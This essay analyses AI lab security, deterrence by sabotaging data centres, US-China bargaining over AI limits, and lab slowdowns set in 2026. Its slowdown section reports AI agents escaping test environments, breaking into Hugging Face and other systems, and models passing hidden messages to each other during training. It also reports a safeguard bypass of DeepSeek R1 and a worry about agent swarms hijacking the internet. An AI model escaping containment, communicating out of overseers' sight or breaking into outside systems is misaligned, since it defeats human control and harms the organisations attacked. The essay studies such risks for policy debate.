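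Jordan and Habryka thought weak security might discourage racing because rivals could copy the winning model. Hendrycks and colleagues think vulnerability to sabotage discourages it because rivals could disable the project. On either view, a lab that improves its security may remove one of its government's reasons not to race.

### How the threat is supposed to work

The argument starts from a state's fear of a rival that is close to superintelligence. The rival could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its AI, and the AI could endanger everyone if it doesn't. Both risks give the state a reason to stop the project, and Hendrycks and colleagues think such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

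To deter a rival's bid for dominance, a state first has to notice it, so it watches the rival's labs and data centres. It also has to let the rival know that it would disable such a project. If the rival carries on anyway, the state can escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks and possibly to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on what these steps mean, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want data centres built far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

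A believable threat of sabotage deters a rival from bidding for dominance. Suppose a state values dominance at 10, the status quo at 5, and a sabotaged bid at 2. If a bid has a 20% chance of surviving sabotage, it is worth 3.6 on average, so the state holds back. If better security raises that chance to 40%, the bid is worth 5.2 and the state goes ahead. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how even imperfect security can defeat deterrence if it makes a bid worth more than the status quo.

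### Stealing a model and disabling a project

A state that gets inside a leading rival's data centre could copy the model or damage the project. Either makes the rival less likely to have the final model to itself, which gives it less reason to race. But theft leaves two developers with a dangerous model, while successful sabotage leaves none until the target rebuilds. This is a strong reason to prefer sabotage for anyone who worries mainly about losing control of AI.

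Sabotage also gives more influence to countries with few chips. They couldn't do much with a stolen frontier model, but they might still be able to disable a rival's. However, sabotage has to be repeated each time the target recovers, whereas a model only has to be stolen once. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks slow DeepCent but never stop it.

A thief wants the victim to notice nothing, while a state that relies on deterrence wants its rival to know what it could do. But if the state reveals how it would get in, the rival can fix the vulnerability. This makes threats of cyberattack hard to prove, whereas a country can display a missile without losing the ability to use it.

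A lab that discovers an intruder also can't easily tell whether the intruder came to steal, to sabotage or just to look. A rival with plenty of chips might well prefer to steal, since a copy of the best model would help it more than delaying the lab would. Weak security could then lead to the close, fearful race that *AI 2027* describes instead of the restraint that Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

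### A level of security that fits both aims

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence but also want to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and rogue states, which requires labs to guard their model weights. A lab would therefore have to keep out weaker attackers but leave the great powers able to monitor and sabotage its project.

On RAND's scale, SL3 would probably stop most terrorists, but stopping a rogue state with skilled hackers might require SL4. SL4 looks like the best fit for deterrence by sabotage, because a great power could still get in if it made the break-in a top priority.

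But SL4 would be hard to maintain as a compromise. A rogue state with access to a model like GPT-6 Astra could attempt attacks that once required a great power. If the lab improves its defences to keep the rogue state out, it may keep out the great power too. A great power that can get in can also steal the weights, which Levin and Aschenbrenner wanted to prevent.

RAND's scale also measures only how hard the weights are to steal. In principle, a lab could make its weights almost impossible to copy while leaving its buildings exposed and publishing what its models can do. For example, a slow outgoing connection makes it hard to extract a file of several terabytes, but it doesn't shield the building or hide the model's abilities.

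Other measures make theft, sabotage and spying all harder. Isolating a network and checking all its code keep out saboteurs as well as thieves. Vetting staff removes people who might steal a model, damage it or tell a foreign government how good it is. A lab can make up for the information foreign governments lose by letting an outside evaluator report on its unreleased models, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, but it can't so easily replace the opportunity for limited sabotage.

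The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would make this trade-off severe. It would isolate each cluster in a single building, so a rival would find it very hard to interfere covertly but would know where to aim a missile. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects can resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence depends on missiles alone and becomes dangerously unstable.

Missiles are a poor substitute for the milder steps. Bombing a nuclear power's territory could start a nuclear war, so its leaders may doubt that anyone would do it. If they guess wrong, or if the attacker has misread what their lab was doing, the result is much worse than a damaged training run. SL5 could therefore make a conflict over AI more dangerous even if it protects the weights very well.

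### Knowing when a rival has gone too far

Deterrence also fails if a state can't tell when its rival is bidding for dominance. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman accepts that large data centres, chip factories and power supplies are comparatively easy to observe. But satellite images can't show whether a building full of chips is answering customers' questions or automating AI research. The public learned of Anthropic's stronger unreleased model in August 2026 because the company chose to disclose it.

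A critic of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for a slowdown, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. Radar stations can detect missiles and bombers soon after launch, and each side knows the other can see them. The critic argues that mutual assured destruction would work much less well if the only warning of a nuclear attack were a panel of quarrelsome experts agreeing that one had probably begun, and thinks AI puts governments in roughly that position.

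False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival's project is a real bid for dominance. If a spy agency catches 90% of real bids and mistakes 10% of ordinary projects for real bids, about a third of its alarms will be right. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit an ordinary project, but if it waited for better evidence, it might act too late.

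Supporters of deterrence can answer that uncertainty also discourages the state making the bid, because it doesn't know what its rival has noticed. The rival can also ask questions, issue a warning or demand an inspection before it attacks. This is a good answer if AI progress is slow. But if the jump from automated research to superintelligence takes nine months, as in *AI 2027*, there may be little time for any of these steps.

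Even with perfect information, a government would still have to decide which projects are acceptable. Automated AI research could lead quickly to superintelligence, so it is the obvious place to draw a line. But leading labs are already automating their research, and a government that drew the line there would be threatening them over their ordinary plans. If it waited until a lab had built superintelligence, it might no longer be able to act. A lab could also advance in steps that each look too small to justify an attack.

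The AI Futures Project describes such a dispute in its plan. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because a model could gain dangerous abilities after passing its safety tests. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, make threats and yell at each other until both countries agree to a ban.

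The critic thinks governments would want a way to settle such disagreements before they resorted to destroying each other's data centres. Otherwise, the critic asks, is the plan "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis?" A member of the project replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better system, but that even a loose arrangement would be much better than the present situation. It may well be, since governments today have neither the information nor the rules. But good information won't prevent a crisis if the two countries honestly disagree about what is safe.

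### The temptation to strike first

Nuclear deterrence is relatively stable because some weapons, such as missiles on submarines, would survive a surprise attack. Friedman argues that data centres, by contrast, are valuable economic hostages, and a government that fears losing them has a reason to act before its rival does. He thinks deliberately leaving data centres vulnerable could encourage pre-emptive attacks, seizures or hasty destruction during a false alarm.

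This objection needs qualifying, because destroying a rival's data centres doesn't destroy its missiles, and the rival can still use them against the attacker's data centres. A first strike therefore gains less than it would against weapons that couldn't survive one. The rival's ability to hit back would weaken if armies came to depend on AI, because an attack on its data centres would then partly disarm it.

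One side may also have more to lose than the other. The critic of *AI 2040* gives the example of China's economy depending less on AI chips than America's. If both countries lost their data centres, China would come out relatively stronger, so it might trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. American leaders could foresee this and refuse the arrangement.

Hardening can create a similar temptation. Labs improve their security gradually, and each improvement has an innocent explanation, such as protection against criminals or competitors. No single step need alarm a rival state, but it may eventually realise that it will soon be unable to interfere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the risks of a race and consider it especially plausible when a state can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. If that state's labs were about to become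 unreachable, waiting for more evidence would look riskier to its rivals.

Even a lab that had prepared for SL5 might need months to activate it, and a rival that had relied on cyberattacks might see those months as its last chance to launch one. The lab could reduce this danger by preparing its defences before its models became frightening, when a rival would have less reason to attack.

One country may also secure its labs much faster than the other. If American labs became impossible to sabotage while Chinese labs remained vulnerable, only China would still be deterred. Some Americans would presumably welcome that. In September 2026 a report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, urged the United States to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching AGI, and to begin preparing drills, according to Wilkins in *Former Obama Admin Official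 Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026). WinFuture also covered the idea in *Irrer Vorschlag* ("Crazy Proposal", 2026).

Threats to sabotage only Chinese projects would not slow an American front-runner. They would protect its lead, much as better security would, and leave it free to spend the extra time on safety or on racing. China would have a strong reason to hide its projects, which would make them harder to monitor.

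Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that hardening is slow and never complete. A lab can't hide a large data centre from satellites, and protecting one against missiles would take years and be obvious to rivals. If Habryka is right that a determined state can nearly always get in, the threat of cyberattack will last too. But labs aren't leaving themselves vulnerable to keep the peace, and a company could hardly tell its customers that it was doing so. Labs will probably stay vulnerable only while good security is difficult or expensive.

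### Vulnerability by agreement

The AI Futures Project would replace this accidental vulnerability with a deliberate one. In its plan, *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and then build a system that lets each destroy the other's computing power, which the project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Fudenberg and Koh cite both this plan and *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, as outlines of how the threat of sabotaging or destroying data centres might sustain cooperation between the two countries. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat already exists without any agreement.

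The governments would start by taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locating the existing ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate that they could find 98.5% of these, partly from manufacturers' sales records. The governments would then move the chips to data centres that both countries could inspect with monitoring technology, which would take a year or two to develop.

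Under the arrangement described in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, most American data centres would be in Mongolia, next to China, and most Chinese ones would be in Canada, next to the United States. American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it could stop sending them, which would be faster than a long cyber campaign and less violent than a missile strike.

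This comes closer than SL4 to satisfying both of Hendrycks and colleagues' aims. Astral Codex Ten describes slow outgoing connections and guards who search people for storage devices. These measures would make the weights very hard for any thief to copy, while both governments could see what the models did and shut them down. Weights can therefore be protected without shielding data centres or hiding progress, but this seems to require an agreement and specially designed hardware, which a lab can't replace by choosing the right security level on its own.

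The shutdown system would need excellent protection. A terrorist who blocked the messages could do enormous economic damage without stealing anything. Each government would also have to trust that the other couldn't secretly get around the system, for example by altering its own chips to run without permission.

Astral Codex Ten assumes that a cheating government hides the 1.5% of chips that inspectors can't find and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI it can. The project calculates that this effort would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. This is one reason it doesn't want the slowdown to last indefinitely.

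Forethought is more worried about what happens if the deal collapses, as arms agreements sometimes do. While the deal holds, the world keeps making chips but limits their use in AI research. Forethought argues that a country that broke the deal could suddenly use all the accumulated chips, setting off a much faster intelligence explosion than the one the deal had prevented.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous it would be to have no deal. Forethought notes that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to cause extinction, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if the risk were 10%, and a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented a sudden explosion, a broken deal could be far more dangerous than no deal. The threat to destroy the chips is meant to prevent this, so it would have to work when the two governments trusted each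 other least.

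## Whether a secure lead helps or hinders agreement with China

The system in *AI 2040* can exist only if the United States and China agree to build it. People who want such an agreement disagree about whether the United States should secure a long lead before negotiating. Some think it should, because China will accept limits only when it is clearly behind. Others worry that an American government with a long, secure lead would no longer want limits.

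### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, argues for a long American lead. Anthropic expects a close race to weaken safety in both countries. If Chinese models match American ones or are close behind, it argues, companies will feel more pressure to release products before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Aschenbrenner made the same claim about developers, but Anthropic extends it to regulators.

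Most of Anthropic's evidence is about Chinese labs. In 2025 only three of the top 13 had published any results from safety tests, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, used a common trick to get round the safeguards on DeepSeek's R1-0528, the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese labs also often publish a model's weights, which lets anyone remove its safeguards.

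These figures are a good reason to want American labs to stay ahead of Chinese ones, but they don't show that a close race makes labs careless. The American models did much better on CAISI's test even though Chinese competitors were only months behind, so the close race hadn't destroyed the American models' safeguards. And if labs take more risks because they are behind, a longer American lead could make Chinese labs even less careful.

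Anthropic thinks the United States could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which is about what Aschenbrenner wanted. But Aschenbrenner hoped to protect the lead mainly by guarding weights and secrets, while Anthropic concentrates on chips and distillation. It wants more money for enforcement against chip smugglers. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also wants to stop Chinese companies from renting banned chips abroad, which they can do because American export law covers the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models this way in South-East Asia.

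Anthropic asks for a law that makes clear distillation is illegal. It also wants labs and the government to share what they know about the thousands of fake accounts that Chinese labs use to query American models.

Chip controls would limit what a thief could do with stolen weights, though none of these measures would make weights harder to steal. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. In Levin's example, the leader had only five times the thief's computing power.

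Anthropic says a long lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI. But in its favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, so American labs haven't given up any of it to be more careful. Anthropic also rejects the idea that the competition has a finish line. Its view therefore resembles Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that profit from every increase in their lead, where a longer lead can make the leader less willing to slow down.

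The company supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and believes they would go best if the United States had a large advantage. It also says a lead is necessary to get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. A lead could well improve the terms for the United States, but that doesn't mean it would make a deal more likely.

### Negotiating from ahead

Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, thinks the Chinese Communist Party would be much more likely to cooperate on safety if American AI were "comfortably ahead", because the party seeks power. A government that hopes to overtake its rival has little reason to accept a limit that would stop it from doing so.

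Smith also describes how a country with much better AI might be able to hack its rival's banks and erase people's savings, while using the same AI to protect its own networks. The rival couldn't hack back, and a nuclear attack would be a wildly excessive response. China would have a strong reason to negotiate before it ended up in that position, but also a strong reason to speed up.

The size of the United States' current lead depends on what is compared. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which slightly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding software flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but was far behind at turning them into working attacks (54.4% to 78.0%). Smith notes that the original Mythos had finished training in January, about seven months before GLM-5.3 appeared.

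The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that Chinese and open-weight models usually lag by around eight months. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between open and closed models in 2026. Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would fit within an eight-month lead but not a four-month one.

IFP's report, published in August 2026, recommends lengthening the lead and preparing for joint limits. Like Anthropic, IFP wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation. It also wants the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and CAISI to agree on guidelines for protecting weights from theft, and to test them in a government facility. IFP hopes the extra lead would give the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated AI research.

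The limits IFP proposes would apply only after AI research crosses an agreed danger threshold. Governments would then encourage labs to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. IFP doesn't think research has crossed the threshold yet, but it wants American officials to use their talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to check compliance.

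Several of those checks could work without giving inspectors the weights. A meter could record a data centre's power use, from which inspectors could infer what kind of work its chips were doing. A trusted computer could repeat a small sample of the work to check whether it matched the owner's description. An AI inspector could examine secret files, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. None of this technology is mature, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on it. Without this technology, governments would probably have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut down data centres.

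IFP's plan may make agreement harder. The plan calls for American agencies to spy more on Chinese labs and to "track and mislead" foreign operations that spy on American ones. China would then have less reason to believe what it learned about American progress, whether from its spies or from American officials. The checks in any agreement would have to be good enough to overcome that suspicion.

### How security changes the terms

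A country that secures its lead can still agree to limits, but it may want more in return. Suppose a deal is worth 100 in total to the two countries, and each would get 30 without one. They can easily settle on 50 each. If the leader then secures its labs so that its rival can't steal its models, it can expect 60 without a deal, and the follower only 10. A deal could still benefit both, but the leader would no longer accept an even split.

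| | Leader without a deal | Follower without a deal | Shares the leader can get in a deal | Leader's share if they split the gain equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before security | 30 | 30 | 30 to 70 | 50 |
| After security | 60 | 10 | 60 to 90 | 75 |

A deal is still possible, because 60 and 10 add up to only 70. But the leader now refuses an equal split, because it would get 10 less than it could on its own. In this example, Smith's argument holds for the follower, which would now accept a much worse deal. The worry about a secure leader also holds, because the leader has become harder to satisfy.

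A secure lead therefore blocks an agreement if only equal limits are on offer. Equal limits could easily be the only option, since neither government would want to defend a treaty that let the other do more. A common ceiling on capability would be especially hard on the leader, which would have to stop there and wait while the follower caught up.

The leader would give up less under a common speed limit, because slowing both sides equally preserves the lead. If the follower is eight months behind and both sides agree to work at half speed, the follower needs 16 months to reach the leader's present capability, and by then the leader has advanced just as far. Inspectors might find such a limit harder to check, though, because they would have to measure how fast each side was improving.

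The follower could also offer something else in exchange for equal limits. If it added trade concessions worth 15, the leader would end up with 65 and the follower with 35, and both would be better off than without a deal. The two governments already bargain over AI and trade at the same meetings. China has agreed to buy at least 25 million tons of American soybeans and 10 million tons of coal over two years, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

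A smaller improvement in security would do less harm to the negotiations, because the leader accepts an equal split as long as it expects less than 50 without a deal. Fear of its own AI would also make the leader more willing to agree. If it realised that going ahead alone carried a 25% chance of a disaster that would leave it with nothing, it would expect 45 without a deal instead of 60, and would accept equal limits again.

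A leader that expects to secure its labs next year could take 50 now or wait for 75. On these numbers, it should wait unless it thinks the chance of disaster in the meantime is more than one in three. Labs don't have SL5 protection yet, so equal limits may be easier to negotiate now than later.

Leaders have sometimes behaved as the example suggests. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly only on terms that favoured it. In September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

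Trump's remark could mean that he saw little need for limits while the United States was ahead, or that he feared limits would cost the country its lead. In the second case, a longer lead might make him more flexible. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, sounded more frightened than complacent that month when he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026).

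### Critics in America

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions seven of Anthropic's assumptions, including that AI will change the balance of power within a couple of years. Ding has studied how earlier technologies spread, and found that electricity took decades to transform armies. If AI takes ten years or more, China will have time to build its own chip industry, and American controls will have encouraged it to do so.

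Anthropic sees little sign of that. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. One of Ding's readers also complained that he hardly considers that AI might improve massively in a short time. The complaint seems fair, since leading labs are already automating their research, though armies could still be slow to use the results.

Ding also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. He quotes Armstrong and colleagues' finding that extra teams can sometimes reduce the danger, but that finding has little to do with the size of the lead. Their formula for public information does depend on the lead, and it supports Anthropic's view.

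Ding's point about cooperation is stronger. He argues that tighter chip controls will undermine the safety talks Anthropic says it wants, especially if governments come to rely on chips that can report how they are being used. The United States could build such features into the chips it sells to China, but if China can't buy American chips and designs its own, the United States can't add them. Ding accepts that the controls might still be worthwhile.

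Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he asks what the country is supposed to lead in. It could have the best model for mathematics while China used AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters only if it lets one side do something the other can't counter, such as disabling its rival's weapons with a cyberattack.

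He also fears that an overwhelming American lead would make China think its time to act was running out. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that, if China believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American projects before their advantage became permanent.

Suppose, in the bargaining example, that China expects a confrontation to be worth 15 to it. China prefers peace while it can expect 30 without a deal, but it prefers confrontation once American security has cut that to 10. The United States can still prevent the confrontation by offering China more than 15, which it has room to do because it needs only 60 for itself. The danger of confrontation is greatest if American officials assume that a weak follower will accept anything.

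### Beijing's reply

China's government has objected to combining a longer American lead with a joint slowdown. Amodei's September 2026 essay on pacing AI development also called for keeping advanced chips out of China. The commerce ministry described the essay as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

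The state-run *Global Times* gathered three researchers to make a similar argument. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei was openly trying to widen the American lead while admitting that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Anthropic would profit if its cheaper competitors had fewer chips, though that doesn't make its safety argument wrong.

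The Chinese critics objected to American restrictions on chips, computing power and models. But tighter security at American labs denies China only what it would otherwise have to steal, and it can hardly complain about that in public. Protecting weights may therefore cause less resentment than chip controls that add the same number of months to the lead, though it would still weaken China's bargaining position.

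### What the two governments agreed

The governments still talked despite the angry response to Amodei's essay. Less than two weeks later, Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among the results. The two countries agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

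*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the text the White House published. That text is almost the same as the Chinese one, but uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, instead of "AI". Neither version limits what a lab may build.

Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). An incident channel doesn't require them to agree about the danger. If an AI agent escaped from a lab and began attacking computers abroad, both countries would benefit from a quick warning, whichever was ahead in AI.

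In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue came without any commitment to slow AI development. A week later, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

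Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. The phrase could cover anything from a shared list of tests to a ban on certain experiments. Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, without defining it.

We can learn little from these agreements about how a secure leader would behave, because the United States' lead was not secure when it made them. They do show that the two countries can cooperate while they compete over chips. The United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting, and China agreed to the guardrails anyway. But China gave up very little by agreeing to a dialogue and a hotline, so Ding's warning about chip controls may still prove right when the two sides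 discuss limits that would slow their labs.

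## The leading labs' slowdown of 2026

The American and Chinese governments haven't agreed to slow any lab down, but in the second half of 2026 two of the leading labs slowed parts of their own work. OpenAI did so mostly because its AI agents kept breaking out of their test environments. Anthropic delayed its next model, partly to protect the weights better.

### The letter and the Hugging Face incident

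In July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to back international work on the tools that governments and labs would need to pace automated AI research, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They did not yet ask for a slowdown. The signers included Amodei, his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

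Critics called the signers naive about China or suspected them of wanting rules that would favour their own companies. Others asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself (The AI Daily Brief, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026). But each company could stop only its own work, so Anthropic's Amodei could not have stopped OpenAI's.

That summer OpenAI tested the hacking ability of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered only afterward that its models had been able to leave each other messages during months of training, according to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists other places the agents went, including a German software wiki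 and a non-public Medicare portal in Australia. OpenAI has warned more than 100 organizations.

The agents did little damage, but their developers had briefly lost control of their own technology. This gave labs a reason for caution that the American bomb programme never had.

### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which alarmed him. He thought that within six to 12 months, a more capable but equally badly behaved swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

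People proposed pausing AI in 2023, but Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models have the faults that researchers need to study. He believes labs could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability.

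Aschenbrenner also wanted a year or two, but he hoped to get it from an American lead. Amodei's plan relies more on coordination:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same access as employees, so that they can check whether the lab keeps its safety promises.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
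3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, who make it harder for a lab to cheat but don't slow it down. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that labs needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too.

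### OpenAI's unplanned stops

OpenAI halted its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August. In late September it paused training again after agents escaped from a supposedly secure test environment, and it cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns. Parrack estimates that OpenAI has lost weeks to months through failed training runs, pauses and the cancelled release.

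OpenAI was reacting to accidents, so these stops are weak evidence of how it would use time to spare. They do suggest that a lab can lose several weeks and remain competitive, since OpenAI had a model as good as the best by mid-November. Fortune observed in early September that OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to appear more careful, but neither wanted to slow down so much that customers left for a better model.

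### What Anthropic did in November

On 30 November Anthropic announced a larger set of changes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents them as first steps towards rules that he wants Congress to impose on every frontier lab. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, gives the details:

| What Anthropic is doing | How far it goes |
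|---|---|
| Delaying the pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if progress on safety disappoints |
| Holding back the general release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse |
| Moving technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards | Dozens in recent months and more than 100 now, including senior leaders of capability research |
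| Waiting before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment |

Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

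Most of these measures are temporary. Anthropic could restart pretraining in January, resume releases once its misuse detection improves, and drop the 14-day wait if the experiment goes badly. Amodei hopes to formalize the steps over time, but so far the clearest standing commitment is the evaluators, who have begun work.

Six weeks is also short compared with the security work that remains. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but its target for a major hardening of those systems is July 2027, about six months after pretraining is due to start. The weights won't be finished until some time after January, so the hardening may still be done in time to protect them. If the hardening is late, Anthropic will have to decide whether to delay again.

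The 14-day wait probably slows research by much less than 14 days, because Anthropic can keep using its previous model. Suppose the previous model doubles the speed of research and the new one would make it two and a half times as fast. During the wait, the lab does work that would take 28 days without AI, instead of 35. With the new model, it could make up the lost work in about three days. The main benefit of the wait may be that researchers get two weeks to look for problems in a model before it helps design the next one.

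Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and let a government agency make it much longer. On the same assumptions, a 90-day wait would delay research by 18 days.

### The race went on

Anthropic announced its delay three weeks after releasing Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of model capability, beating the record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eight days after the release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Constantin reports that, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

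METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that speed, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a three-month delay would have in 2025. A rival whose research has also accelerated can make more progress during a pause of the same length.

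Amodei defends staying at the front with what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This works better for a leading company, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

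Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as an admission that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top. He points out that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes in a footnote. If so, the case for leading depends on how much more influence a company has in first place, and Amodei doesn't estimate that.

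The response to the September essay is some evidence for his theory, because OpenAI promised to admit evaluators within a day. But admitting evaluators takes little time away from research. A better test would be whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind delays a training run because Anthropic did.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, 11 days after the company went public. The price could have risen for other reasons, and investors counting on years of growth may see a six-week delay as harmless. Still, a sharp fall would have been a warning to other executives thinking of slowing down.

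### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day as Amodei. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want labs to agree on the limits and to have safeguards ready before each step up. They also think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, so the limits would be a series of checkpoints with no final stopping point.

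To agree on a limit, labs need a common measure of capability. Eight days earlier, Pachocki (2026) had suggested perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

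A lab would promise not to go below a certain loss until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Pachocki published OpenAI's own measurements to start the process. He acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer idea of where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with Anthropic's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) offers to work with OpenAI on shared measures but doubts that loss alone is enough. Loss describes a model after pretraining and does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems. He also thinks that labs could easily game the measure and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement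 learning.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight models that predicted text equally well after pretraining but came out at different times. Their capability scores rose 52% as fast as the frontier for open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, a limit on loss that completely halted progress in pretraining would only about halve the speed of AI progress. Labs would probably also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which would make the slowdown smaller.

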